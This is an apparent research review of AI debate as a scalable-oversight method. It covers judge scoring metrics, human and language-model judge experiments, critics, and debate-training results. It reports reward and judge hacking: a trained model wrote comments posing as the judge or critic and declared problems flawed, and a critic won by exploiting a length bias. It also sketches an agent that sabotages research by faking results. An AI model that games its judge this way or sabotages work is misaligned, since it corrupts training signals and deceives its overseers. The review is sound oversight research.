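A judge who agrees with everything can look very accurate. Suppose an adviser gets 88 of 100 answers right, the same share as in Kenton and colleagues' questions with a hidden article. A judge who approves every answer is right 88% of the time but catches none of the 12 mistakes. Another judge rejects 20 answers, 9 of them wrong and 11 right. That judge catches three-quarters of the mistakes but is right only 86% of the time, so plain accuracy ranks the second judge lower.

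Macro-F1 is a score that doesn't reward blanket approval in this way. It starts from F1, which is computed separately for each verdict:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

For the verdict "wrong", precision is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "wrong" and the F1 for "correct", so both verdicts count equally even if one is rare. The judge who approves everything has an F1 of 0.94 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong".

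A logarithmic score uses the judge's stated probabilities instead of the verdicts. The judge receives log₂ p, where p is the probability they gave to the correct answer. A probability of 100% scores 0, 50% scores −1, and 10% scores −3.3. Judges get the best average score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all 100 answers | 88% | 0.47 | −0.53 |
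| Rejects 9 of the 12 wrong answers and 11 of the 88 right ones | 86% | 0.74 | −0.38 |

The last column assumes that both judges give accurate probabilities. The judge who approves everything gives every answer an 88% chance of being right, while the other gives 96% to the answers they approve and 55% to those they reject. Rejecting an answer with a 55% chance of being right makes sense if acting on a wrong answer would do more harm than rejecting a right one. The judge who rejects some answers does better on both macro-F1 and the logarithmic score. Plain accuracy is safer in most debate experiments than it is here, because each question has one right and one wrong answer in random order, and a judge who always picks the same position gets 50%.

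Plain accuracy also hides overconfidence. Suppose two judges are each right 75% of the time, but one always gives their answer a probability of 75% and the other always says 95%. Their average logarithmic scores are −0.81 and −1.14, where higher is better. The overconfident judge would have scored better by always saying 50%, because the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The Brier score, which Khan and colleagues used, penalizes them less. It is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The overconfident judge gets 0.23, compared with 0.19 for the other judge and 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

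Michael and colleagues scored their judges with the logarithm and subtracted 0.05 each time a judge asked for another round.

| Setting | Accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 78% | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 80% | −1.16 |

In every setting except human debate, the average judge would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping, even though the judges were right about three-quarters of the time or more. Much of the shortfall comes from the deductions, which took off up to 0.2 because these sessions lasted about four rounds. Without the deductions, the three averages would be close to −1. The rest comes from overconfidence, which also affected human debate, where judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

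Probabilities are useful if the judge can decline to answer. Parrish and colleagues let judges abstain, and in one version of their two-turn experiment, abstaining was the better choice unless they were at least 75% sure. With rebuttals, 64.7% of the responses were right, compared with 66.7% without arguments. But judges abstained slightly more often with rebuttals, and they were right on 83% of the questions they answered in both conditions. Whether the arguments did any harm therefore depends on how much the score penalizes abstaining.

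Khan and colleagues found a larger benefit from setting aside doubtful cases. Their human judges rated their confidence in each verdict. After debates without questions from the judge, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time and covered 65% of the questions. At every confidence threshold, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For someone who can send the remaining 35% of questions to an expert, the 94% may matter more than the average of 88%.

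## Average gains and new errors

Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without help. After one kind of debate, the judge corrects 20 of the 30 mistakes but gets 10 of the original 70 correct answers wrong. After another kind, the judge corrects 10 mistakes and makes no new ones. Accuracy rises to 80% in both cases.

A correction is a question that the judge gets wrong unaided and right after the debate, and a new error is the reverse. The accuracy gain is the number of corrections minus the number of new errors, divided by the number of questions. It is 10 points for both A and B. The standard of exact correctness doesn't rank them either, because the wrong answer wins 20 debates in each case. B meets it on the 70 questions that the judge would have got right alone, while A doesn't. But the judge can't tell which 70 those are, and didn't need a debate to answer them correctly.

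The tie depends on how good the judge is to begin with. A corrects two-thirds of the judge's mistakes and spoils one in seven right answers, while B corrects one-third and spoils none. If those rates stayed the same, a judge who starts at 40% would reach 74% with A and only 60% with B. A judge who starts at 95% would fall to 85% with A and rise to 97% with B. In general, if a debate corrects a share c of wrong answers and spoils a share b of right ones, a judge with unaided accuracy p ends up with an accuracy of

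p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c.

This is an improvement only if p is below c ÷ (b + c), which is 82% for A. A more accurate judge makes fewer mistakes that debate could correct, and gives more right answers that debate could change to wrong ones.

### People who read one debate

Carro and colleagues asked people the same question before and after a debate, so they could count changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, with one true statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. One pointed out that Concorde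 began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't really exist, so a reader who has never heard of Concorde has to work out which copy is making things up.

The study analyses 507 human judgments from five experiments, but the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from 92 people who each read one debate. Of them, 38 were right at the start and 53 at the end. Nineteen moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and four moved from right to wrong.

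In consultancy, another 80 people talked to a single adviser, who defended an assigned statement. Sixteen of them corrected a mistake and 18 made a new one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Consultancy corrected a slightly larger share of initial mistakes than debate did (41% against 35%), but 44% of the people who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one, compared with 11% in debate. In these small samples, having an opponent mainly helped people who were already right to keep their answer. Consultancy also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 in debate.

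The gain from debate is statistically significant (p = .028), but its size is uncertain. The 92 people first scored below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because the false statements were written to sound plausible. Their final score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, which would produce a score at least that high about one time in eleven.

In two of the other experiments, another 232 people read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right after it. The debate led 58 people to correct a wrong answer and 25 to abandon a right one. The gain is about 10 points rather than 16, but the larger sample makes it more convincing.

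In the larger sample, debate corrected 35% of wrong answers and changed 16% of right answers to wrong ones. If those rates held for everyone, debates like these would improve accuracy only for people who were already right less than about 69% of the time. The rates may not hold, since people who know more about a subject are probably harder to mislead.

Carro and colleagues also asked beforehand about a more general belief, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. In the group of 92, people whose general belief was false went from 20% correct to 44%, and people whose general belief was true went from 62% to 70%. Neither change is significant on its own. The misinformed people seem to have gained more, but most of them still chose the wrong statement.

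Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same rate as people who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. It may, but 58.4% is not significantly better than chance for a group this size, and the true difference between the two groups could plausibly be more than 10 points in either direction.

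### Language models as judges

The same debates had mixed effects on language models acting as judges. The table shows models that received no instructions about what to believe. Each model judged nearly all the debates twice, with the order of the arguments reversed the second time.

| Judge | Verdicts | Accuracy before | Corrections | New errors | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 198 | 84.8% | 13 | 2 | 90.4% |
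| Gemini 3 Flash | 198 | 92.9% | 6 | 0 | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 196 | 91.8% | 10 | 11 | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 198 | 86.4% | 8 | 11 | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 190 | 85.3% | 5 | 17 | 78.9% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain is statistically significant (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's loss falls just short of significance (p = .068). Claude's accuracy also fell with consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041).

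Gemini 3 Flash's results resemble those of debate B, with a few corrections and no new errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about one verdict in nine, but its corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out, so its accuracy barely moved. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the debates had not affected its verdicts.

These models probably knew most of the facts from their training, so they had little room to improve. To get more judges who started out wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. With these instructions, debate raised GPT-5.2's average accuracy from 51.5% to 52.5%. It pushed the judge further towards what it already believed, raising accuracy from 86.4% to 99.5% when the belief was true and lowering it from 16.7% to 5.6% when the belief was false.

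Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with the false belief. All of these results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model to answer from its assigned point of view but also to abandon that view if the arguments were strong enough. A model that stuck to a false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

### Votes and discussions

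Combining several people's verdicts helped. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read debates on the same question, and took a majority vote in each. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With more weight given to the votes of more confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains are significant.

Irving and Askell had raised this possibility in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, citing Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem implies that a majority vote improves judgments that are slightly better than chance and worsens those that are slightly worse. For example, three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time reach 65% by voting, and three who are each right 40% of the time fall to 35%. Individuals in these experiments were right slightly less than half the time before the debate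 and slightly more than half afterwards. Voting moved both rates further from half, so the gain looks larger for groups than for individuals.

Discussion did not help in the same way. In one experiment, 127 people discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy fell slightly, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person discussed the question with two language models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

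Discussion could make panels of language models less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Accuracy started near 50% by design, because half of the panels had a majority of judges with the false belief. The drop came mainly from panels whose majority had the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

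Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models were 61.3% accurate before the debate, 58.3% after reading it, and 64.3% after discussion. Half of the gain from discussion therefore made up for accuracy lost while reading the debate. The judges also had personas with different traits, such as religion and political views, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the personas from the effect of using different models. Larger panels were not reliably better than smaller ones, which is what jury theory predicts when judges tend to make the same mistakes.

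### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues suggest why debate helps some judges and not others. In their version of debate, a strong model writes a solution to a problem and argues that it is correct. A second copy of the model, the critic, either agrees or disagrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend a position it would not have chosen, and nothing is hidden from the judge. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from coloured grids. A computer can check the answers to both.

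The table shows the change in macro-F1, in percentage points, compared with the same exchange without the critic. Macro-F1 weights right and wrong solutions equally. The table also shows how often a review of transcripts found that the judge had worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Task | Stronger model and judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checks for itself, without and with a critic |
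|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4, not significant | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2, not significant | 67%, 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |

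Debate helped in three of the five pairings, where the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and the share of right solutions it rejected stayed about the same. Hearing only from the author of a solution tends to make a judge approve it, whether or not it is right. A critic can give the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes the program fail.

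Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain:

- The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution.
- The judge must check what the critic says, instead of treating it as testimony to summarise.

Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge. Those two judges also did less of their own checking after the critic's input (last column). In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough.

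Because the two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues caution that their five pairings support only a hypothesis about the models they tested, not a general law. They also can't fully separate the two conditions from general ability, partly because the puzzles were much harder than the programming tasks.

The rebuttals added little. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening position reached the same verdict as judges who also saw the rebuttals on 94% to 99% of problems. The gain therefore came from one independent check of the solution. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second independent adviser that wrote and defended its own solution did not close the gap.

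This condition on the critic may also explain some of Claude Sonnet 4's poor results in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Claude could already answer most of the questions, so the debaters had little to add, and half the arguments it received supported a false statement.

### Fact checks that made judges worse

Letting judges check a few facts made them less accurate in an experiment on debates about invented countries. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions three times, and both could read a page-long description of the country. The judge could not see the description, but it could use another model to check whether it supported a claim from the debate. That model could answer yes, no or not addressed.

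With no checks, a judge as large as the debaters picked the wrong side in 1.9% of the 318 debates. The error rate rose to 8.8% with one check and 9.4% with two, then fell to 5.3% with five. With 20 checks, the judge made no errors in a smaller set of 39 debates. A much smaller judge, Llama 3 8B, had an error rate of 18.6% with no checks, 21.4% with one, 26.1% with two and 23.0% with five.

The transcripts show two causes. The larger judge was usually misled by an answer about a true or nearly true claim. In one debate, it asked whether the text stated that one side had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it. The model answered no, which made the honest debater look like a liar. The smaller judge more often asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. When the answer was yes, it concluded that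 the debater was also right about the main question.

Extra evidence never lowers an ideal judge's accuracy on average, so these judges must have given the answers too much weight. A wrong answer to one question can outweigh the rest of the debate if the judge treats it as the only established fact.

The experiment compares debates with different numbers of checks, but doesn't show how the judges would have done without a debate. Even with no checks, the larger judge was right 98% of the time about countries it knew nothing about. This may be because the honest debater argued very well, or because the correct answers were recognisable from their wording. In the published example, the correct answer is longer and more detailed than the wrong one.

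### Advisers who may change their minds

Another way to reduce new errors might be to stop asking the debaters to win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models look for the point on which their disagreement depended. After each exchange, either model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five turns, and a weaker model then gave the final answer. In the debates used for comparison, the models had to defend their original answers throughout.

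The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which the two models had disagreed and exactly one of them was right.

| What the judge sees | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question and its options | 19.6% |
| Both models' separate arguments | 57.0% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| A discussion aimed at agreement | 62.1% |

Judges were almost 30 points more accurate with a debate than without one, because the debate narrowed their options. An unaided judge had to choose among all the answers, while a judge who had seen a debate could choose between the two that the models defended. Picking one of those two at random would be right 50% of the time, and on average the arguments did not help judges do better than that.

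The advantage of discussion came mostly from one pair of models. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, judges were right 67.6% of the time after a discussion and 46.3% after a debate. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, judges were right 56.5% of the time after a discussion, 52.2% after a debate, and 59.3% when they just read the two models' separate arguments.

The judge also rarely had to choose between two answers after a discussion, because the models agreed in at least 96% of cases. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% accuracy therefore mainly measures how often the models agreed on the right answer. Someone who knew which model in each pair was more often right on these questions could have scored 64.6% by always taking that model's original answer.

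Letting a model change its mind can correct its errors, but it can also make it give up a right answer. About 50% of GPT-4o's changes of answer were from wrong to right, and 36% were from right to wrong. Jiang and colleagues use the term "agreement trap" for cases where both models settle on the wrong answer. On the hardest set of questions, GPT-4o and Claude reached the wrong answer through discussion in about six cases out of ten, even though one of them had been right at the start. A debate at least shows the judge that there is a disagreement, whereas a discussion can end with nobody defending the right answer.

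Jiang and colleagues assume the models are trying to find the truth. A model that wanted to mislead the judge could pretend to be persuaded, or persuade the other model. Their results are useful for combining the opinions of cooperative models, but they don't show that discussion is safer than debate when one side may be dishonest.

### Is there a threshold of ability?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell expected debate to magnify both the strengths and the weaknesses of a judge's reasoning, so they guessed that it would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. They called the idea "only intuition" and warned that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many.

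Judges' accuracy before the debate does not predict whether debate helped them. People started at under 50% and improved. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at about 85%, but one improved and the other got worse. In the earlier tests by Kenton and colleagues in which nothing was hidden from the judge, the weakest and strongest judges both did worse with debate than when they answered the questions directly.

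Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate may work best when the debaters know more than the judge, but not so much more that the judge can't assess what they say. The results for human judges count against this idea, because the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest, yet they still benefited from debate.

Starting accuracy is probably the wrong measure of ability, though. It mostly reflects what a judge already knows, and Irving and Askell's guess is about how well a judge evaluates arguments. A judge can be much better at one than the other, as results from three small open models show. All three were well above the people in accuracy before the debates, but Llama 3.1 8B then fell from 74% to 63%, Gemma 3 4B from 72% to 48% and Qwen2.5 7B from 68% to 59%. Only Gemma's drop is statistically significant.

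The order of the arguments explains much of this. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. A judge that always sided with the first speaker would be right half the time, however much it knew beforehand. A debate can therefore make such a judge lose most of the benefit of its own knowledge, which fits the idea that debate harms judges who are bad at evaluating arguments.

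Other results fit the guess less closely. On programming tasks, the judge that gained from a critic could solve more of the problems alone than the two that did not. The judges that gained on puzzles could solve very few alone, but the puzzles were harder, so those scores can't be compared with the programming scores. Elasky and colleagues found that checking the critic's claims predicted a judge's gain better than general ability did. When Jiang and colleagues grouped judges by how well they did alone, the weakest group scored 6.3 points higher after a discussion than after a debate, while the two stronger groups scored 3.7 and 2.8 points higher after a debate. This suggests that debate is harder to judge than discussion, but the differences are small and come from a single pair of models.

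The experiments support the claim that some judges evaluate arguments too poorly for debate to help them. They don't locate a threshold of ability, or show that a single one exists. To test for one, researchers would need to measure a judge's ability separately from whether debate helps that judge; otherwise the hypothesis would be true by definition. They could swap the order of the arguments and see how often the verdict changes. They would also need several verdicts from each person. Carro and colleagues' participants judged one debate each, so the study can't show whether the people who made new errors were poor judges or were unlucky with the debate they got.

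The guess is also about debaters who play optimally, but none of the models in these experiments had been trained against their judge. A person who can judge a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 might fall below the threshold when the debaters have been trained on thousands of that person's verdicts.

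## Which standard a training signal has to meet

Training changes the model in whatever way earns more reward from the judge. The model's answers soon differ from the ones it gave at the start, so a judge who assessed the early answers accurately may be less accurate on later ones. Measuring the judge's accuracy before training can't reveal this.

### The case for any improvement

Without debate, the same judge would set the rewards alone for answers that nobody can easily check. If debate makes that judge right more often, the model learns from better labels and should perform better. Any gain in accuracy is therefore worth having, even if the judge is still often wrong.

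Comparing debate with an unaided judge assumes that the unaided judge is the real alternative, but sometimes there are others. A program can check arithmetic or test whether code runs, and a developer can leave a task out of training until someone finds a good way to judge it. Irving and Askell argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that an AI system facing a doubtful and possibly catastrophic decision can usually wait safely while people gather more information. A developer with doubtful labels can also wait, though the resulting system will be less capable. The unaided judge is therefore the right comparison mainly for tasks that developers would train on even without a good way to judge them.

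The argument also assumes that better labels make better systems. Irving and Askell broadly agree, writing that anything that gets higher-quality answers from people makes aligned AI more likely, though they don't set a minimum. But they also expect debaters to adapt to the judge, by learning either to help or to exploit the judge's weaknesses. If debaters learn to exploit the judge, the labels' initial quality is a poor guide to their final quality. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic can reduce the number of wrong solutions a judge approves, but they did not train a model on the improved verdicts. They call debate a targeted tool for improving reward labels, not a complete safety mechanism.

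### The case for correctness

In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers, and each update makes the rewarded ones more likely, including wrong answers the judge approved by mistake. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, hypothesise that strong optimisation will find and exploit flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. If so, the errors the judge still makes will become more common during training. High average accuracy is also not enough if a single wrong answer can do great damage.

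Suppose a model is learning to solve maths problems. Out of every 100 answers, 90 are real attempts, of which 60 are right and 30 are wrong. The other ten are all wrong and cite an impressive theorem that doesn't apply. The judge marks every real attempt correctly but is fooled by the theorem every time, so it marks 90 of the 100 answers correctly.

A real attempt earns a reward two times in three, while citing the theorem earns one every time, so training makes the model cite the theorem more often. Once the model does nothing else, the judge approves every answer and is wrong about all of them, even though the judge hasn't changed.

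Now suppose that the judge's errors are random, so that each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong whatever the answer. A right answer is rewarded 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, whether or not it cites a theorem. Citing the theorem no longer increases the expected reward, so the model stops doing it.

| | Judge always falls for the theorem | Judge errs at random |
|---|---|---|
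| Judge's accuracy before training | 90% | 90% |
| Average reward for a real attempt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Average reward for citing the theorem | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Model's accuracy after training | 0% | 67% or more |
| Judge's accuracy after training | 0% | 90% |

Random errors slow training down but don't change its direction. Even a judge who gave the wrong verdict at random 40% of the time would reward right answers more often than wrong ones, and so would be better for training than a judge who is 90% accurate but makes systematic errors. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) likewise expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones.

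Debate can also make the judge more accurate without improving the trained model. Suppose the unaided judge also approved ten of the 30 wrong attempts because their working was too long to follow, and debate exposes those ten but not the theorem. The judge's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but training can end with a model that never gives a right answer, just as it could without debate.

This case is also open to objection, because training can only reinforce an answer that the model produces at least occasionally. If a trick turns up once in a million answers and training involves 100,000, the trick has only about a one in ten chance of appearing at all. Longer training weakens this protection, as does anything that moves the model's answers closer to the trick.

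Debate also trains the model against a critic that learns, even though the judge stays the same. If the first debater starts citing the theorem, the critic earns rewards for explaining why it doesn't apply, provided the judge can follow the explanation. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think adding this critic might stop a model from exploiting a fixed judge.

Training also requires less than exact correctness. Right answers only have to receive more reward on average than any wrong answer the model could learn to give. This standard still covers every kind of wrong answer, but it lets the right side lose some debates by chance. The 3/5 guarantee for debaters with limited computation would be enough, but an average accuracy of 60% would not.

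Whether one wrong answer can do great damage depends on how people use the system, which is a separate question from how they train it.

### Debaters trained to win

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports the first experiment in which training debaters made a judge more accurate. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and they argued about stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on earlier human verdicts. The researchers rewarded each speech according to how confident the judge would be in that debater's answer at the end of the debate.

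The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version before this training. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate with the better debaters, although the training did not use the correct answers as rewards. The judge sided with consultants, who argued without an opponent, 36% of the time before they were trained and about 50% afterward, but became no more accurate.

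After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while consultants quoted 70% fewer, and nearly all the quotations in a consultant's second speech had already appeared in the first. When the researchers replaced the judge with GPT-4o, the debaters that had done well with the original judge still did well (the two sets of win rates had a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned what persuaded one particular judge.

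These results are evidence that an opponent can discourage judge hacking, at least over two rounds of training with a small model. But they measure the judge's accuracy, not the model's. The researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so the model had no chance to learn to choose the right one.

### Training a model to solve problems through debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper described in Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its own answers. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a language model provides the rewards. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

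The researchers compared two ways of using the judge. In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In debate, Bob reads Alice's solution and writes a short critique before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times, and Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, so if six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The same model plays Alice and Bob. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice on the answer key, which neither of the other methods used for its rewards.

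| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell as rewards kept rising |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | Accuracy levelled off |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The baseline is a whole training run with an unaided judge, so the gain of 2.1 percentage points is in the model's accuracy, not the judge's. Debate closes about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the answer key. The researchers consider the size of this gain less important than what happened as training continued. A developer without an answer key can't see when the baseline reaches its peak, so they may well train past it and end up with a worse model than they had before. With debate, it matters much less when they stop.

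In the baseline, Alice learned to write comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained them when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. She also learned to use authoritative language and to declare problems flawed. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Debate mostly prevented this, although Alice still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

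The benefit of debate seems to depend on a critic that keeps learning. In preliminary runs with a fixed critic, debate did no better than the baseline. Without a critic, showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster hacking than showing it one.

A rebuttal from Alice made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a model almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and only a critique. This somewhat supports the idea that weak judges can benefit from longer debates, although both debaters used bluster as well as mathematics.

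In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong final answers. During training, Alice soon went back to solving the problems, with or without Bob. The researchers think solving them was easier than misleading the judge. As they acknowledge, an instruction in a prompt is a mild test, and a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might not change so readily.

Debate meets the accuracy-gain standard in this experiment but not the correctness standard, because a quarter of the final answers are wrong and the model trained on the answer key does better. The baseline results support the main argument for requiring correctness, since the baseline model got worse as it learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Debate prevented this during these runs. The researchers don't know why accuracy then stopped improving, or whether the same would happen on tasks without clear answers.

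### A critic can hack the judge too

Bob's reward depends on the judge as much as Alice's does. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques became much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may keep Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training, unless the rules restrict the debaters.

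Bob pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but even with the limits he also quibbled over the wording of problems, used capital letters and called her mistakes catastrophic. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because he lost rewards when he agreed with Alice.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob, the debater who attacks Alice's answer, may lie. After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer, so Bob's arguments matter only for their effect on her. They compare him to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues the client's side whether or not it is right. A solution that survives the strongest possible attack is probably a good one. But they admit that they had hoped for something other than shouting.

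Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on maths problems. Kenton and colleagues report that the solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. They suspect the task was too easy. The model could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

A judge who makes more mistakes can train a more accurate model. Suppose a critic is so aggressive that the judge approves only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of the solutions are right, the judge's accuracy is 35%, which is worse than guessing. Yet a right solution is still four times as likely to be approved as a wrong one, so training favours right solutions. For the judge with the blind spot for theorems, 90% of the verdicts were right, but the answer with the highest reward was wrong. Judge accuracy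 can therefore understate or overstate the quality of a training signal.

But this training signal is easily lost. If the critic becomes slightly more persuasive and the judge rejects every solution, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so training can't favor the right ones. This may explain what happened to Alice's accuracy when Bob had no word limit.

Bob also made slow progress in a separate test, where Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever it was. He learned to classify solutions accurately when they rewarded him for that alone, so the difficulty was in getting the judge to agree. They suggest that the judge was too stubborn, or its verdicts too noisy, for Bob to learn from.

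### How far judge hacking goes

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested much smaller models without debate. The two models being trained had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and solved school maths problems. Wang paired them with judges from several model families, most of them larger than the model they judged.

In Wang's 12 pairings of a model with a judge, no model's accuracy on new problems rose by more than 4 percentage points, but the judge's approval rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% while the judge's approval rate rose from 68% to nearly 100%. When Wang trained the same model on an answer key, its accuracy stayed near 33%, so the judge's rewards must have caused the fall.

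A better judge, with 7 billion parameters, limited the damage, and the smaller model finished training as accurate as it started. But even this judge missed a larger share of mistakes as training went on, approving 16% of the model's wrong answers at the start and 47% late in training. It accepted one solution in which the larger of the two models gave the total of 5, 8 and 28 pictures as 31 instead of 41.

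Wang examined whether judge hacking depends on the judge's quality or on its lead over the model. Across the 12 pairings, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less severely. In the two comparisons Wang had planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner, which counts against the idea that a large lead protects a judge. The sample is too small to establish what determines how quickly a judge is fooled.

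This gives some support to the case for accepting any improvement over an unaided judge. If better judges are hacked less, a debate that makes a judge better at recognising right answers could limit how far a model can exploit it. But a critic can also introduce new weaknesses, as Bob did, and Wang's experiments had no critic.

### How many mistakes a safety case can allow

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch one for a system trained through debate. In their example, an AI company uses a somewhat superhuman agent for its own research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a research paper, and starts afresh after the company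 resets the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to optimal play.
2. Debaters who play that way give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The company continues to debate the agent's actions and retrain it while it is in use, so its error rate stays below a limit, ε.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

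The second claim resembles Kovařík and Carey's average standard. Reducing an unaided judge's error rate from 30% to 10% through debate would be a large gain, but the safety case would still fail if ε had to be 0.1%. The safety case does not require exact correctness, however.

Buhl and colleagues don't give a figure for ε, because it depends on how many bad actions the agent would need for sabotage. Suppose the agent takes 500 actions in a run, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being bad. Sabotage that takes five bad actions would then succeed in about one run in 6,000, while sabotage that takes only one would succeed in 39% of runs.

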